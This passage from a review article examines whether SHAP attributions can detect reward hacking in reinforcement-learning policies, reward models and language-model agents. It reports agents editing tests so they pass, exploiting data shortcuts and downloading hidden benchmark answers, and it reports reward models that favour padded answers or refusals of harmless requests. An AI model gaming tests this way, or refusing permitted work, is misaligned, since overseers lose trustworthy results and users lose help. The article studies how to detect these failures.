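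The forecast in the simulation appears to be the demand that actually follows, and Bezold and colleagues leave forecast errors to future work. A policy that learned to rely on a perfect forecast might do badly with an imperfect one. SHAP cannot show whether this reliance is reasonable or excessive, because the forecast would rank near the top in both cases. Feeding the policy wrong forecasts in the simulation and recording the pressure would be a more direct test.

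The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for switching compressors too often. As written, it has no penalty for pressure that is too low, so a controller that left every compressor off would get the highest possible reward. The trained policy instead raises output when the pressure falls, so something else in the simulation presumably discourages low pressure. Someone checking for reward hacking would want to know what that is, because the policy saves energy by running at a lower pressure. Its SHAP values cannot show whether the factory's tools still get enough air.

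### A steroid policy and the doctors it learned from

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about when to treat it with steroids (glucocorticoids). *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes a policy that recommends a dose for each 24-hour period, from none to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The researchers developed the policy from the hospital records of 3,070 patients and tested it on the records of 372 patients from another database, but did not use it to treat anyone.

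The policy takes 17 features as input, including age, gender, weight, blood pressure, blood sugar and two severity scores. The researchers chose these features from 29 candidates because they helped predict death in hospital. They then computed SHAP values for the learned policy and for the "clinician policy", which represents what the doctors did. Gender, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate ranked high for both.

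The researchers conclude that the policy used information that doctors would recognize. They did not state an expected ranking beforehand or test the attributions by changing features, but they warn that SHAP cannot establish causal links between these features, the steroids and the outcomes. Because the records leave out influences such as antibiotic decisions and the doctors' judgement, the researchers describe the policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a causal rule for treatment.

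The rankings for the policy and the doctors come from the same records and the same 17 features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent rankings would be. The training method, conservative Q-learning, also penalizes doses that rarely appear in the records, which keeps the policy close to the doctors' habits. The rankings would therefore probably be similar whether or not the doctors had good reasons for their decisions.

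If the doctors gave men higher doses than equally ill women for no medical reason, gender would rank high for the clinician policy and probably for the learned one too. Gender could also rank high for both policies for a legitimate reason, for example if men and women responded differently to steroids, so agreement between the two rankings does not show which explanation is correct. The article does not explain the role of gender, though it explains the clinical meaning of several other features, including prior steroid exposure, which is not among the 17 it lists.

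Gender's importance could also come partly from how it was represented in the data. For feature selection, the researchers scaled each continuous feature so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. If the policy's inputs were scaled the same way, gender, coded as 0 or 1, would always be about 0.5 from its mean. With heart rates between 40 and 180 and a standard deviation of 18, a typical patient's scaled heart rate would be only about 0.1 from its mean. In a linear policy with equal coefficients, gender would then have about five times the global importance of heart rate.

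An auditor could change each patient's recorded gender, keep everything else the same and count how often the recommended dose changes. Retraining the policy without gender would show whether it performs as well. The researchers compared the policy's estimated benefit across subgroups, including men and women, and found it generally positive, but that result doesn't rule out an unjustified use of gender.

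Similar rankings also do not imply similar decisions. In the second database, doctors gave steroids to 46.5% of patients on the first day, while the policy recommended them for only 21.5%. The rankings do not show which approach was better for the patients.

The data also make this hard to settle. The researchers excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so the policy learned nothing from patients who never received them. Yet it differs from the doctors mainly in withholding steroids more often.

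The estimated returns also seem puzzlingly high, at 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the doctors in the first database. The final reward was 1 if the patient survived and −1 if not, and 38.6% of these patients died, so the doctors' average final reward should be about 0.23. The researchers also tried adding small rewards for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, but these were worth at most 0.15 per day for up to seven days, too little to raise the average to 1.84. The researchers may have rescaled the rewards or counted survival differently, but an auditor should resolve this before giving any weight to the feature ranking.

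Disagreement with experts would not prove that a policy is faulty either, because such a policy is meant to improve on current practice. It would be fairer to ask doctors who had not seen the SHAP results to list the relevant features and say how each should affect the dose, then compare their answers with those results. The doctors' answers could still share the biases in the records, but the comparison could at least produce evidence against the policy.

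### When SHAP explains a different model

Some papers train both a policy and a separate model that predicts outcomes, then compute SHAP values only for the predictor. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, studied patients who take herbal medicine to prevent relapses of a chronic bowel disease. They used the records of 1,181 patients to train a model that predicts relapse within a year. They also used data from 4,141 scheduled visits to train a policy that recommends reduced, standard or intensified herbal treatment.

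The SHAP values explain the relapse prediction. How reliably patients took their medicine had the highest global importance (0.699), followed by two markers of inflammation, calprotectin (0.358) and C-reactive protein (0.347), and the dose of one of the herbs (0.341). These four features also ranked near the top on two other measures of importance, which supports the ranking for the predictor.

Li and colleagues argue that the high ranking of several herb doses is a reason to optimize doses with reinforcement learning. That does not follow from the SHAP values alone. Doctors may prescribe more to patients they expect to relapse, in which case the dose would help predict relapse even if it had no effect. The SHAP values also do not show how the policy chooses a treatment. The policy receives only six features, none of which is the dose of an individual herb.

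A sound policy and an accurate predictor may need to rank features differently. Patients who often skip their medicine are more likely to relapse, so a relapse predictor should give adherence a lot of weight. But the best response might be to help them take the medicine they already have, and then adherence might have little effect on the dose a sound policy recommends.

Li and colleagues examined the policy's recommendations directly and found that it intensified treatment as calprotectin rose. This pattern is sensible, but they had partly built it into the objective, which penalizes intensifying treatment when the disease is inactive. They also found that 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit when the doctor's choice had matched the policy's, compared with 59.6% when it had not. Because treatments were not randomized, the difference could also reflect which patients the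 policy and the doctors tended to agree on.

The sepsis researchers make a similar leap when they support their SHAP results with studies showing that vital signs predict how patients fare. A feature that predicts death should not necessarily determine a steroid dose.

### A ventilator fault that a SHAP ranking could miss

One of the clearest reports of a suspicious medical policy did not use SHAP. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained policies on the records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions of COVID-19 patients. The policies used 158 features to set the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath out.

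The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. In an initial evaluation on historical records, 17,182 policies did well. When the researchers re-evaluated these policies with different weightings of short-term improvements in breathing against final outcomes such as survival, only 56% still did well. Varying the weightings helps check for reward hacking because it reveals policies that look good only under one version of the reward. It would still miss a fault common to all the versions.

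Roggeveen and colleagues then examined the values that the remaining models assigned to each combination of settings. One model had passed both evaluations and made recommendations that seemed clinically reasonable, but it assigned unusually low values to one combination of moderately high pressure and very high oxygen, so a policy based on it would rarely recommend that combination. They considered this a bias that could disqualify the model from clinical use. They did not establish its cause, but the low values may partly reflect how ill the patients were when doctors chose those settings.

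A SHAP ranking could easily have missed this. If a model undervalues an action by the same amount in every state, SHAP includes that constant in the average output and attributes none of it to the 158 features. The ranking could therefore be full of clinically sensible features and still not show the problem. Comparing the average value of each action, as Roggeveen and colleagues did, reveals it without any attribution.

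### A box beside the target

The closest case to SHAP exposing a fault comes from a simulated task in which the experimenters planted a misleading cue. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a small room must pick up the one of three coloured balls named in its instructions. The room may also contain a red box, beside either the correct ball or a wrong one. An agent could therefore learn to look for the box instead of following the instructions.

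The researchers compared a neural-network policy with one built from decision trees. The tree-based policy earned higher rewards wherever the box was, and when there was no box. To find out why, they computed SHAP values for the score each policy gave to picking up the correct ball. For the tree-based policy, the ball had the highest value, followed by the instructions. The network relied heavily on the cells around the ball, and the instructions had a negative value. The researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations.

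This comes closer to a direct test of SHAP on a policy than the earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, because it combines a known misleading cue with altered rooms. But the SHAP values shown come from the last action of one successful run, and the researchers already knew how the policies had performed when they interpreted these values. The box also appears to have lowered the network's score for picking up the ball, when it should have raised it if the network had learned to treat the box as a sign of the correct ball.

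The network earned lower rewards in every arrangement, which may only mean that it learned the task less well. A stronger test would be to move only the box during a run and check whether the network reaches for a different ball.

### How often do these reports test their attributions?

The four recent studies that used SHAP differ in what they explained and how they checked it.

| Study | Output explained with SHAP | Expected ranking stated beforehand | Test of the attribution | Fault reported in the policy |
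|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bezold and colleagues | Total of compressor commands | Only in general terms | Input sweeps and gradients | None |
| *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* | Steroid dose | No | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Relapse risk | No | Two other importance measures | None |
| *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* | Score for picking up the correct ball | Implied by the task | Altered rooms | Reliance on surroundings, in the neural network |

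None of the three applied studies reported a fault in its final policy. The fourth study, a benchmark, did report a fault, but in the method that the researchers were trying to improve on. Four studies are too few to estimate how often such audits find faults, but there is reason to expect applied reports to confirm that a policy is sensible, because the people who audit a policy have usually built it and may fix or abandon one with a strange feature ranking before they publish.

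They can also explain almost any ranking after the fact. Bezold and colleagues took the high rank of compressor 1 in their barely trained agent as a sign that the agent had not learned plausible control. When the fully trained agent also ranked compressor 1 above the forecast, they suggested that the compressors and forecasts interact in more complex systems. Both explanations may be right, but without a prediction made in advance, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the trained controller.

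In the bridge-maintenance study, the researchers predicted that the feature used only for set-up would rank last, and it did. A SHAP audit could include the same kind of check.

The more often faulty policies produce plausible rankings, the less such a ranking should reassure an auditor. Suppose experts would find the ranking plausible for 95% of sound policies and 80% of faulty ones. If half of all policies are sound, a plausible ranking raises the probability that a policy is sound from 50% to only 54%. If only 20% of faulty policies produced plausible rankings, the probability would rise to 83%. None of the applied studies measured how often faulty policies produce plausible rankings, although they could have estimated it with a trial audit using planted shortcuts.

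There seems to be no published case in which SHAP values first revealed a reward hack in a trained policy and a later test confirmed it. Such cases may have gone unpublished, since companies have little reason to report faults in their own controllers. Even so, the argument for using SHAP to detect reward hacking cannot rest on a record of successes. The nearest precedent is the missing ghost penalty in Ms. Pac-Man, which Greydanus and colleagues found with the help of saliency maps.

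## Studies of people reading attributions

An audit can fail even if every SHAP value is accurate, because a person still has to judge from a ranking or plot whether the policy is sound. Most experiments on how well people judge reinforcement-learning agents from explanations have used saliency maps, and apparently none has compared people who saw a policy's SHAP values with people who only watched it act.

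Each experiment measured one or more of accuracy (whether a person's answer about the agent is correct), confidence (how sure the person feels), and satisfaction (how clear or useful the person finds the explanation). An audit needs accuracy, but confidence and satisfaction are easier to measure because the researchers don't have to know the right answer.

### Do explanations add anything to watching the agent?

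Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were hurt.

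All participants saw the map, the agent's choice and the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. The reward bars showed how many future points of each type the agent predicted for each possible action. The saliency maps were closer to a SHAP audit of named features than most saliency maps are, because the researchers made them by changing meaningful properties, for example by turning a friend into an enemy.

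At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, those who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

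Participants also predicted each attack before they saw it. No group got better at this over the session, although three of the groups had seen explanations of all the earlier decisions. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, all four groups did no better than guessing. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people in the group with both explanations found the amount of information confusing. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

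The reward bars revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. This would have been hard to notice from its behaviour, since the trained agent attacked allies only when it had no alternative. Eight of the about 60 people who saw the bars pointed out the fault, and nobody who hadn't seen the bars did.

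Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested saliency maps on 133 people recruited online. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One received the normal points, one received a reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

Participants watched a summary of each agent's play in five short clips. Some saw clips from random moments, while others saw clips that an algorithm had selected because the agent's value estimate for its best action was much higher than for its second best. About half the people in each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

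Participants then named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct answers and losing points for wrong ones. They also chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they picked the one with the higher game score.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Correct choice of agent | Satisfaction after naming objects (1 to 5) |
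|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selecting the clips significantly improved the object scores, both with and without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either task, but with only about 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The maps may have helped people who saw selected clips describe the agents' strategies (scoring 2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man. These results suggest that which states auditors examine may matter more than the attributions for those states.

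An earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found no advantage for attributions. Object saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting the agent's actions.

The hint-pixel survey by Greydanus and colleagues had a more favourable result, but its maps highlighted dots that had no role in the game. In Pac-Man, the maps mostly highlight things any player would look at, so a viewer has less reason to be suspicious.

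### Working out an agent's goal

Someone checking for reward hacking wants to know what the policy is pursuing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people work this out. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life as fast as possible. The last goal was meant to look irrational to people.

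The researchers showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked them which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
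| Video of the agent acting from a similar state | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People who saw saliency maps did no better than guessing. For every goal, their most common answer was wrong. For example, they most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. People who saw reward forecasts did well only on that agent, which they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognize it by the minus sign.

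No group saw the agent's behaviour without an explanation, but the most successful explanation was itself a video of that behaviour. The comparison favours the video because it covers many steps, while a saliency map covers one decision. Still, the result fits the theoretical argument that attributions for actions give little information about the reward. SHAP values for named features might be easier to read than a saliency map, but they would have the same limitation.

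Experienced auditors might do better than these participants, some of whom said the survey or the explanations confused them. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with saliency maps than without. But each group had only four or five such people, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Accuracy, confidence and satisfaction

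Towers and colleagues found that people were often sure of wrong answers. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. Very confident answers about the sentences describing the next action were correct 21% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to correctness only for the videos.

Ratings of understanding were just as misleading. People felt they understood the videos and the next-action sentences almost equally well, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. The researchers note that two earlier studies, which asked people about agents' strategies and reward priorities, also found poor accuracy alongside high confidence.

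People who are more accurate are sometimes more satisfied too. In the Huber study, people who saw selected clips named the important objects more accurately and were more satisfied. Their confidence differed little from that of the other groups.

In the human study of ReShap, the method that copies a policy into a simpler model, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitated a Ms. Pac-Man policy, along with feature values from four game states. The participants worked out which action the tree would choose and then rated how much they trusted it. "Accuracy" here therefore refers to how well they predicted the tree's choices. They did not have to interpret SHAP values, and no comparison group did the task without the tree.

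A person could get all four answers right by following the branches, without learning anything about whether the policy is sound. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers from a neural network, not labelled features such as "distance to ghost", so nobody could tell whether they were sensible. The test questions may also come from a different version of the tree, because they give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the published tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81. The paper plots the answers and trust ratings but does not state an overall accuracy.

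| Study | Accuracy measured | Confidence | Satisfaction or trust | Group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Describing the agent, predicting its actions | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Huber and colleagues | Naming objects, describing strategies, choosing the better agent | Yes | Satisfaction | Yes, with video summaries only |
| Towers and colleagues | Identifying the goal | Yes | Ease and understanding | No |
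| Qian and colleagues | Following a decision tree | No | Trust | No |

### How people misread SHAP plots

The best-known study of people using SHAP concerns ordinary prediction models, not policies. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used either SHAP or another interpretability tool. They concluded that data scientists trust such tools too much and misuse them. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, so professional experience with machine learning does not guarantee that someone will read them correctly.

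Readers can misread a plot of a single decision in several ways. In the paddle example, the enemy's position had a SHAP value of 6.4 because the enemy was 8 above its mean and each unit raises the output by 0.8. A reader might mistake 6.4 for the effect of moving the enemy up by 1. The positive sign means only that the feature moved the paddle higher, but a reader might think it means that the feature helps the agent play well.

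Reading an attribution correctly may not help someone predict what the model will do next. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people learned from saliency maps about some of the image features that influenced a classifier, but the maps helped them very little to predict its output for new images. An auditor has to make similar predictions, because the policy will encounter states that the audit did not include.

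### Fitting a story to an attribution

Suppose a saliency map for Ms. Pac-Man highlights a nearby ghost. The agent would need to know where the ghost is whether it was trying to survive, hunt ghosts, lose a life, or eat dots along a safe path. The highlight is therefore no evidence for any one of these goals over the others, but it will seem to confirm whichever one the viewer thought of first.

A SHAP value has a sign, which would narrow the possibilities. If a ghost on the left makes the agent more likely to move right, the agent is probably avoiding the ghost. But a video would usually show the agent moving away too.

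Huber and colleagues saw people invent such stories in their pilot studies. Some participants thought an agent was good because its saliency maps highlighted many areas, which they took to mean it considered more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. If the maps had highlighted one small area, people could have praised the agent for its focus.

Researchers do this too, and as Atrey and colleagues found, they seldom test the stories they publish.

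A study can guard against such stories by using agents for which the right answer is known and by fixing the scoring in advance. Two of the researchers in the Huber study assigned points to every possible object before the study began. They knew what each agent had been rewarded for, but their answer key was still partly a guess because, as they acknowledged, an agent may not respond to the objects a person would associate with its goal. Planting a shortcut in an agent, and confirming with an intervention test that the agent uses it, would provide a more reliable answer key.

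Asking for predictions also helps, because people cannot adjust a prediction after seeing what the agent does. Anderson and colleagues collected predictions before revealing each action and found that better descriptions of the agent did not come with steadily improving predictions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends testing predictions of the agent's next action and its overall goal.

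Researchers can also ask participants for a decision instead of a rating. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), participants said whether they would take control from a Pong policy in particular states, and the researchers checked whether taking over was the right choice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) separately records whether people pick the better of two policies, whether they let the agent act for them, and how satisfied they are with the explanation.

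Another safeguard would be to give some participants attributions from the wrong policy. If those participants found them just as convincing and reached the same verdicts as the others, the real attributions could not have informed the others' judgement.

Researchers could test a SHAP audit directly by showing one group recordings of a policy's behaviour and another group the same recordings with SHAP plots. Half the policies would rely on a planted shortcut, and each person would judge whether one policy was sound or faulty. If 60% of people were right without SHAP and 75% with it, the study would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

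The researchers should report the results for sound and faulty policies separately, because SHAP plots might only make people more suspicious of both.

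## Reward models and language models trained by reinforcement learning

A compressor controller reads a few numbers and outputs a few commands, whereas a language model reads text that can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A SHAP audit would therefore explain the probability of a single next token.

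Attributions for single tokens are rarely what an auditor needs. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, but instead opens the test file, edits a line so that the failing test passes, and runs the tests again. An agent that isn't reward hacking may take the same steps, for instance to correct a mistake in the test. Whether the edit is a hack depends on how the steps fit together, so the attributions for any one token could look sensible even when the agent is hacking.

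The reward also works differently. Many language models train on scores from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, give the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

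Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. If people often chose the longer answer in the training data, the reward model may learn to score answers higher just for being longer, and the language model can then get higher scores by padding its answers.

### Tokens as players

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, treat the tokens of the prompt as players. To make a token absent, they delete it and join the remaining tokens. The payoff is the similarity in wording between the model's answers to the shortened prompt and the full prompt.

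A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coalitions, so their method evaluates every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing and, if the budget allows, a random sample of the other coalitions. A token's score is the average similarity with the token minus the average without it. Unlike the Shapley formula, these averages weight all coalitions equally, so the score generally differs from the Shapley value even if the sample includes every coalition.

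The method was tested by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the original words received more importance. The average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so much of the method's apparent success could be noise.

The choice of payoff is a bigger problem for detecting reward hacking. An agent that fixes the bug and an agent that rewrites the test may both end by reporting that all tests pass, so a payoff based on that report might not distinguish them. An auditor could instead use the share of runs in which the agent hacks, but each coalition would then need several complete runs. A prompt divided into 10 sentences has 1,024 coalitions, so explaining it with 20 runs per coalition would take 20,480 runs.

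The repeated runs are necessary because language models usually pick tokens at random from their predicted probabilities. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that if the software reruns the model each time a coalition appears in the Shapley formula, the values may no longer add up to the total, which violates the efficiency axiom. Storing and reusing one result per coalition fixes this, but the randomness remains because a new audit would store different results.

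Naudot and colleagues also examine methods that need less computation. The simplest removes one feature at a time from the full prompt. If an agent rewrites the test only when the prompt contains both "all tests must pass" and "you may edit any file", removing either sentence prevents the hack, so each gets a value of 1. These values add up to 2, although there is only one hack to explain. Each sentence's Shapley value would be 0.5.

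*SCAR* (2025) also reduces computation, by grouping tokens into phrases. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model for the attribution, which makes exact values practical to compute, but it is meant to find the words in a source text that support an answer. The study closest to a shortcut audit is by Mohammadi, cited in *SCAR*, and used Shapley values to show that tokens with little information can disproportionately influence a language model's decisions.

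### Explaining the reward model instead

A reward model is easier to explain than the policy because it gives one score to a finished response, and normally the same score every time. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the response "I like apples", replacing absent tokens with a blank:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
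| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". For longer responses, the paper uses Owen values, which divide the credit first among groups of tokens and then within each group. For $k$ tokens, this takes about $k^2$ operations instead of $2^k$, so a response of 200 tokens takes about 40,000. Owen values do not generally equal Shapley values, although the paper says they do. If "I" and "like" form a group, the Owen values in this example are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20.

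Koo and colleagues used these values to spread the reward over a response's tokens during training, not to look for hacks. In an example they inspected, almost every version of their method gave the final token a lot of credit. They suspect this is because the reward model learns to produce its score at that position. An auditor could mistake that credit for a sign that the response's content raised the score.

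Token attributions can also miss the best-known fault of reward models, a preference for length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 points per token, so a 400-token response gets 2 points for length alone. If SHAP replaces absent tokens with blanks that still count towards the length, every version has 400 tokens, so the 2 points go into $\phi_0$ and not to any token. If it deletes absent tokens, each token gets 0.005 for length, which looks negligible beside a word worth 0.5.

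### An early audit of learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made an early case for auditing the reward function as well as the policy. They argued that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger may know that the car is going to the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns.

Researchers trained networks to predict the reward in simple games, then examined them with saliency maps and hand-made inputs. In one gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. The saliency maps suggested that the network used only the state after the move, so the researchers guessed that it predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this by removing the goal from the grid. The network then predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal.

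In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout it tracked the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help. Removing the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but left the Breakout predictions unchanged. Michaud and colleagues also tried Shapley values and several other attribution methods, but found that they performed poorly in these image-based games.

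A faulty reward function does not always produce a faulty policy. In a gridworld with two goals, the learned reward function gave very different values from the true one, yet agents trained on either earned almost the same return. The fault would matter if the map contained an object that destroyed all the goals, because the learned reward would then encourage the agent to use it. An attribution can show which inputs affect a reward function's output, but someone still has to find out what behaviour the reward function encourages.

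### Reconstructing the reward and finding suspicious features

An outside auditor may have no access to the reward model. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward model from the language model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

They collect one response from the trained model and four from the original model for each prompt. A new network $R$ gives each response a score and learns to pick out the one from the trained model. The probability it assigns to response $i$ is

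$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

Responses that became more likely during training should therefore receive high scores. The paper tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case.

Next, they split the score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activity inside $R$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The score becomes $\sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$, where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is how much it adds to the score per unit of activity, and $c$ is a constant.

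They then take a set of responses known to be hacks and compare each feature's average contribution on those, $\bar H_i$, with its average contribution on responses in general, $\mu_i$:

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the contribution, and the paper adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The method flags a feature if $H_i$ is above 2 and $\bar H_i$ is positive. For example, if restating the question contributes an average of 0.8 points to hacked responses and 0.2 to responses in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $H_i$ is 3 and the method flags it. If answering the question contributes 2.0 and 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the method does not flag it, because it contributes about equally to both.

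These scores are closely related to SHAP values. As with the linear paddle policy, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution. The numerator of $H_i$ is therefore the feature's average SHAP value on the hacked responses, with responses in general as background data. The main difference from a SHAP audit is that the method scores features inside a reconstructed reward network, not inputs to the policy. A language model has to suggest what each feature means from the text that activates it most. The method also uses examples of hacks to decide which features are suspicious, whereas a SHAP auditor relies on a list of sensible features.

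Beigi and colleagues detect hacks by adding up the contributions of the flagged features in each response. The table gives the probability that a hacked response scores higher than a normal one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Type of hack | Score used in training | Simple rule for that hack | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an imperfect copy of a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
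| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction also gives a precision above 90% for detecting hacked responses, meaning that over 90% of flagged responses are hacks. The summary measure of precision across all thresholds is only 0.78 to 0.84, so precision could exceed 90% only at some thresholds.

Retraining gave further evidence that the flagged features matter. When the researchers penalized these features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model refused harmful requests slightly more often. They compared this penalty with other remedies, such as a penalty on length, but not with a penalty on randomly chosen features.

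The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated. Its detection results therefore provide little evidence about whether an auditor could discover a new kind of hack.

### Records of what agents did

Other researchers detect reward hacking from an agent's actions and the results of those actions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven language-model agents three machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut. In one task, the data came from entities such as users or devices, and each entity had its own offset that the ordinary features could not predict. The training data and the public test contained the same entities, so an agent could look up the offset. The lookup failed on a hidden test, which used new entities.

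Two language models judged the runs, and 57.1% of their verdicts were that the agent had hacked the reward. The rate ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% across agents. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges labeled as hacks, for example by naming it or questioning whether it was valid.

Using an entity's past results is a normal technique when the same entities will appear again, so calling it a hack is debatable if the instructions only ask for the best score. But half the runs included a warning against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0% with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it.

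In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied 456 records selected from more than 31,000 public agent runs. Human annotators found reward hacking in 314 of them. This proportion can't be used to estimate how often agents hack, because the selection was not random and researchers had deliberately elicited some of the hacks. The first hacking attempt typically came 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work.

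In one case, an agent had to work out which records referred to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same reward.

Transcripts alone may not be enough to identify such cases. On tasks chosen because they required evidence from the run itself, a language model that saw only the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. A system that also recorded events such as file access and the inputs to the scoring program was right on 96% of the cases it decided, but it left 18 of 144 cases undecided.

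### What records and attributions can each reveal

A record of a run can show that an agent downloaded the answers and that those answers reached the scoring program. Token attributions for the download command might highlight the task's name and the request for a high score, which an honest agent also needs to read, but they would not show what happened to the file afterwards. As with other policies, knowing which features a language model uses does not establish which goal it pursues.

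Attributions can help explain what prompted an action, and changing the prompt tests this directly. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, adding the warning to an otherwise complete prompt lowered the hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points. This difference is one of the marginal contributions that a Shapley calculation would average. The rate fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

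Attributions can also reveal a bias that no record shows as a suspicious event. For example, a padded answer breaks no rule and may look reasonable by itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can respect every technical boundary and still exploit a weak scoring rule. An auditor with access to the reward model can look for such biases before anyone trains a policy on it.

SHAP could also explain the prediction model that an agent builds. If that model looks up each entity's offset by its identifier, the identifier should have a large SHAP value. In another task, the shortcut was to copy the answer from a nearly identical row in the training data. A model that does this uses the same 50 features as one that doesn't, so its SHAP ranking could look normal.

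### The missing direct test

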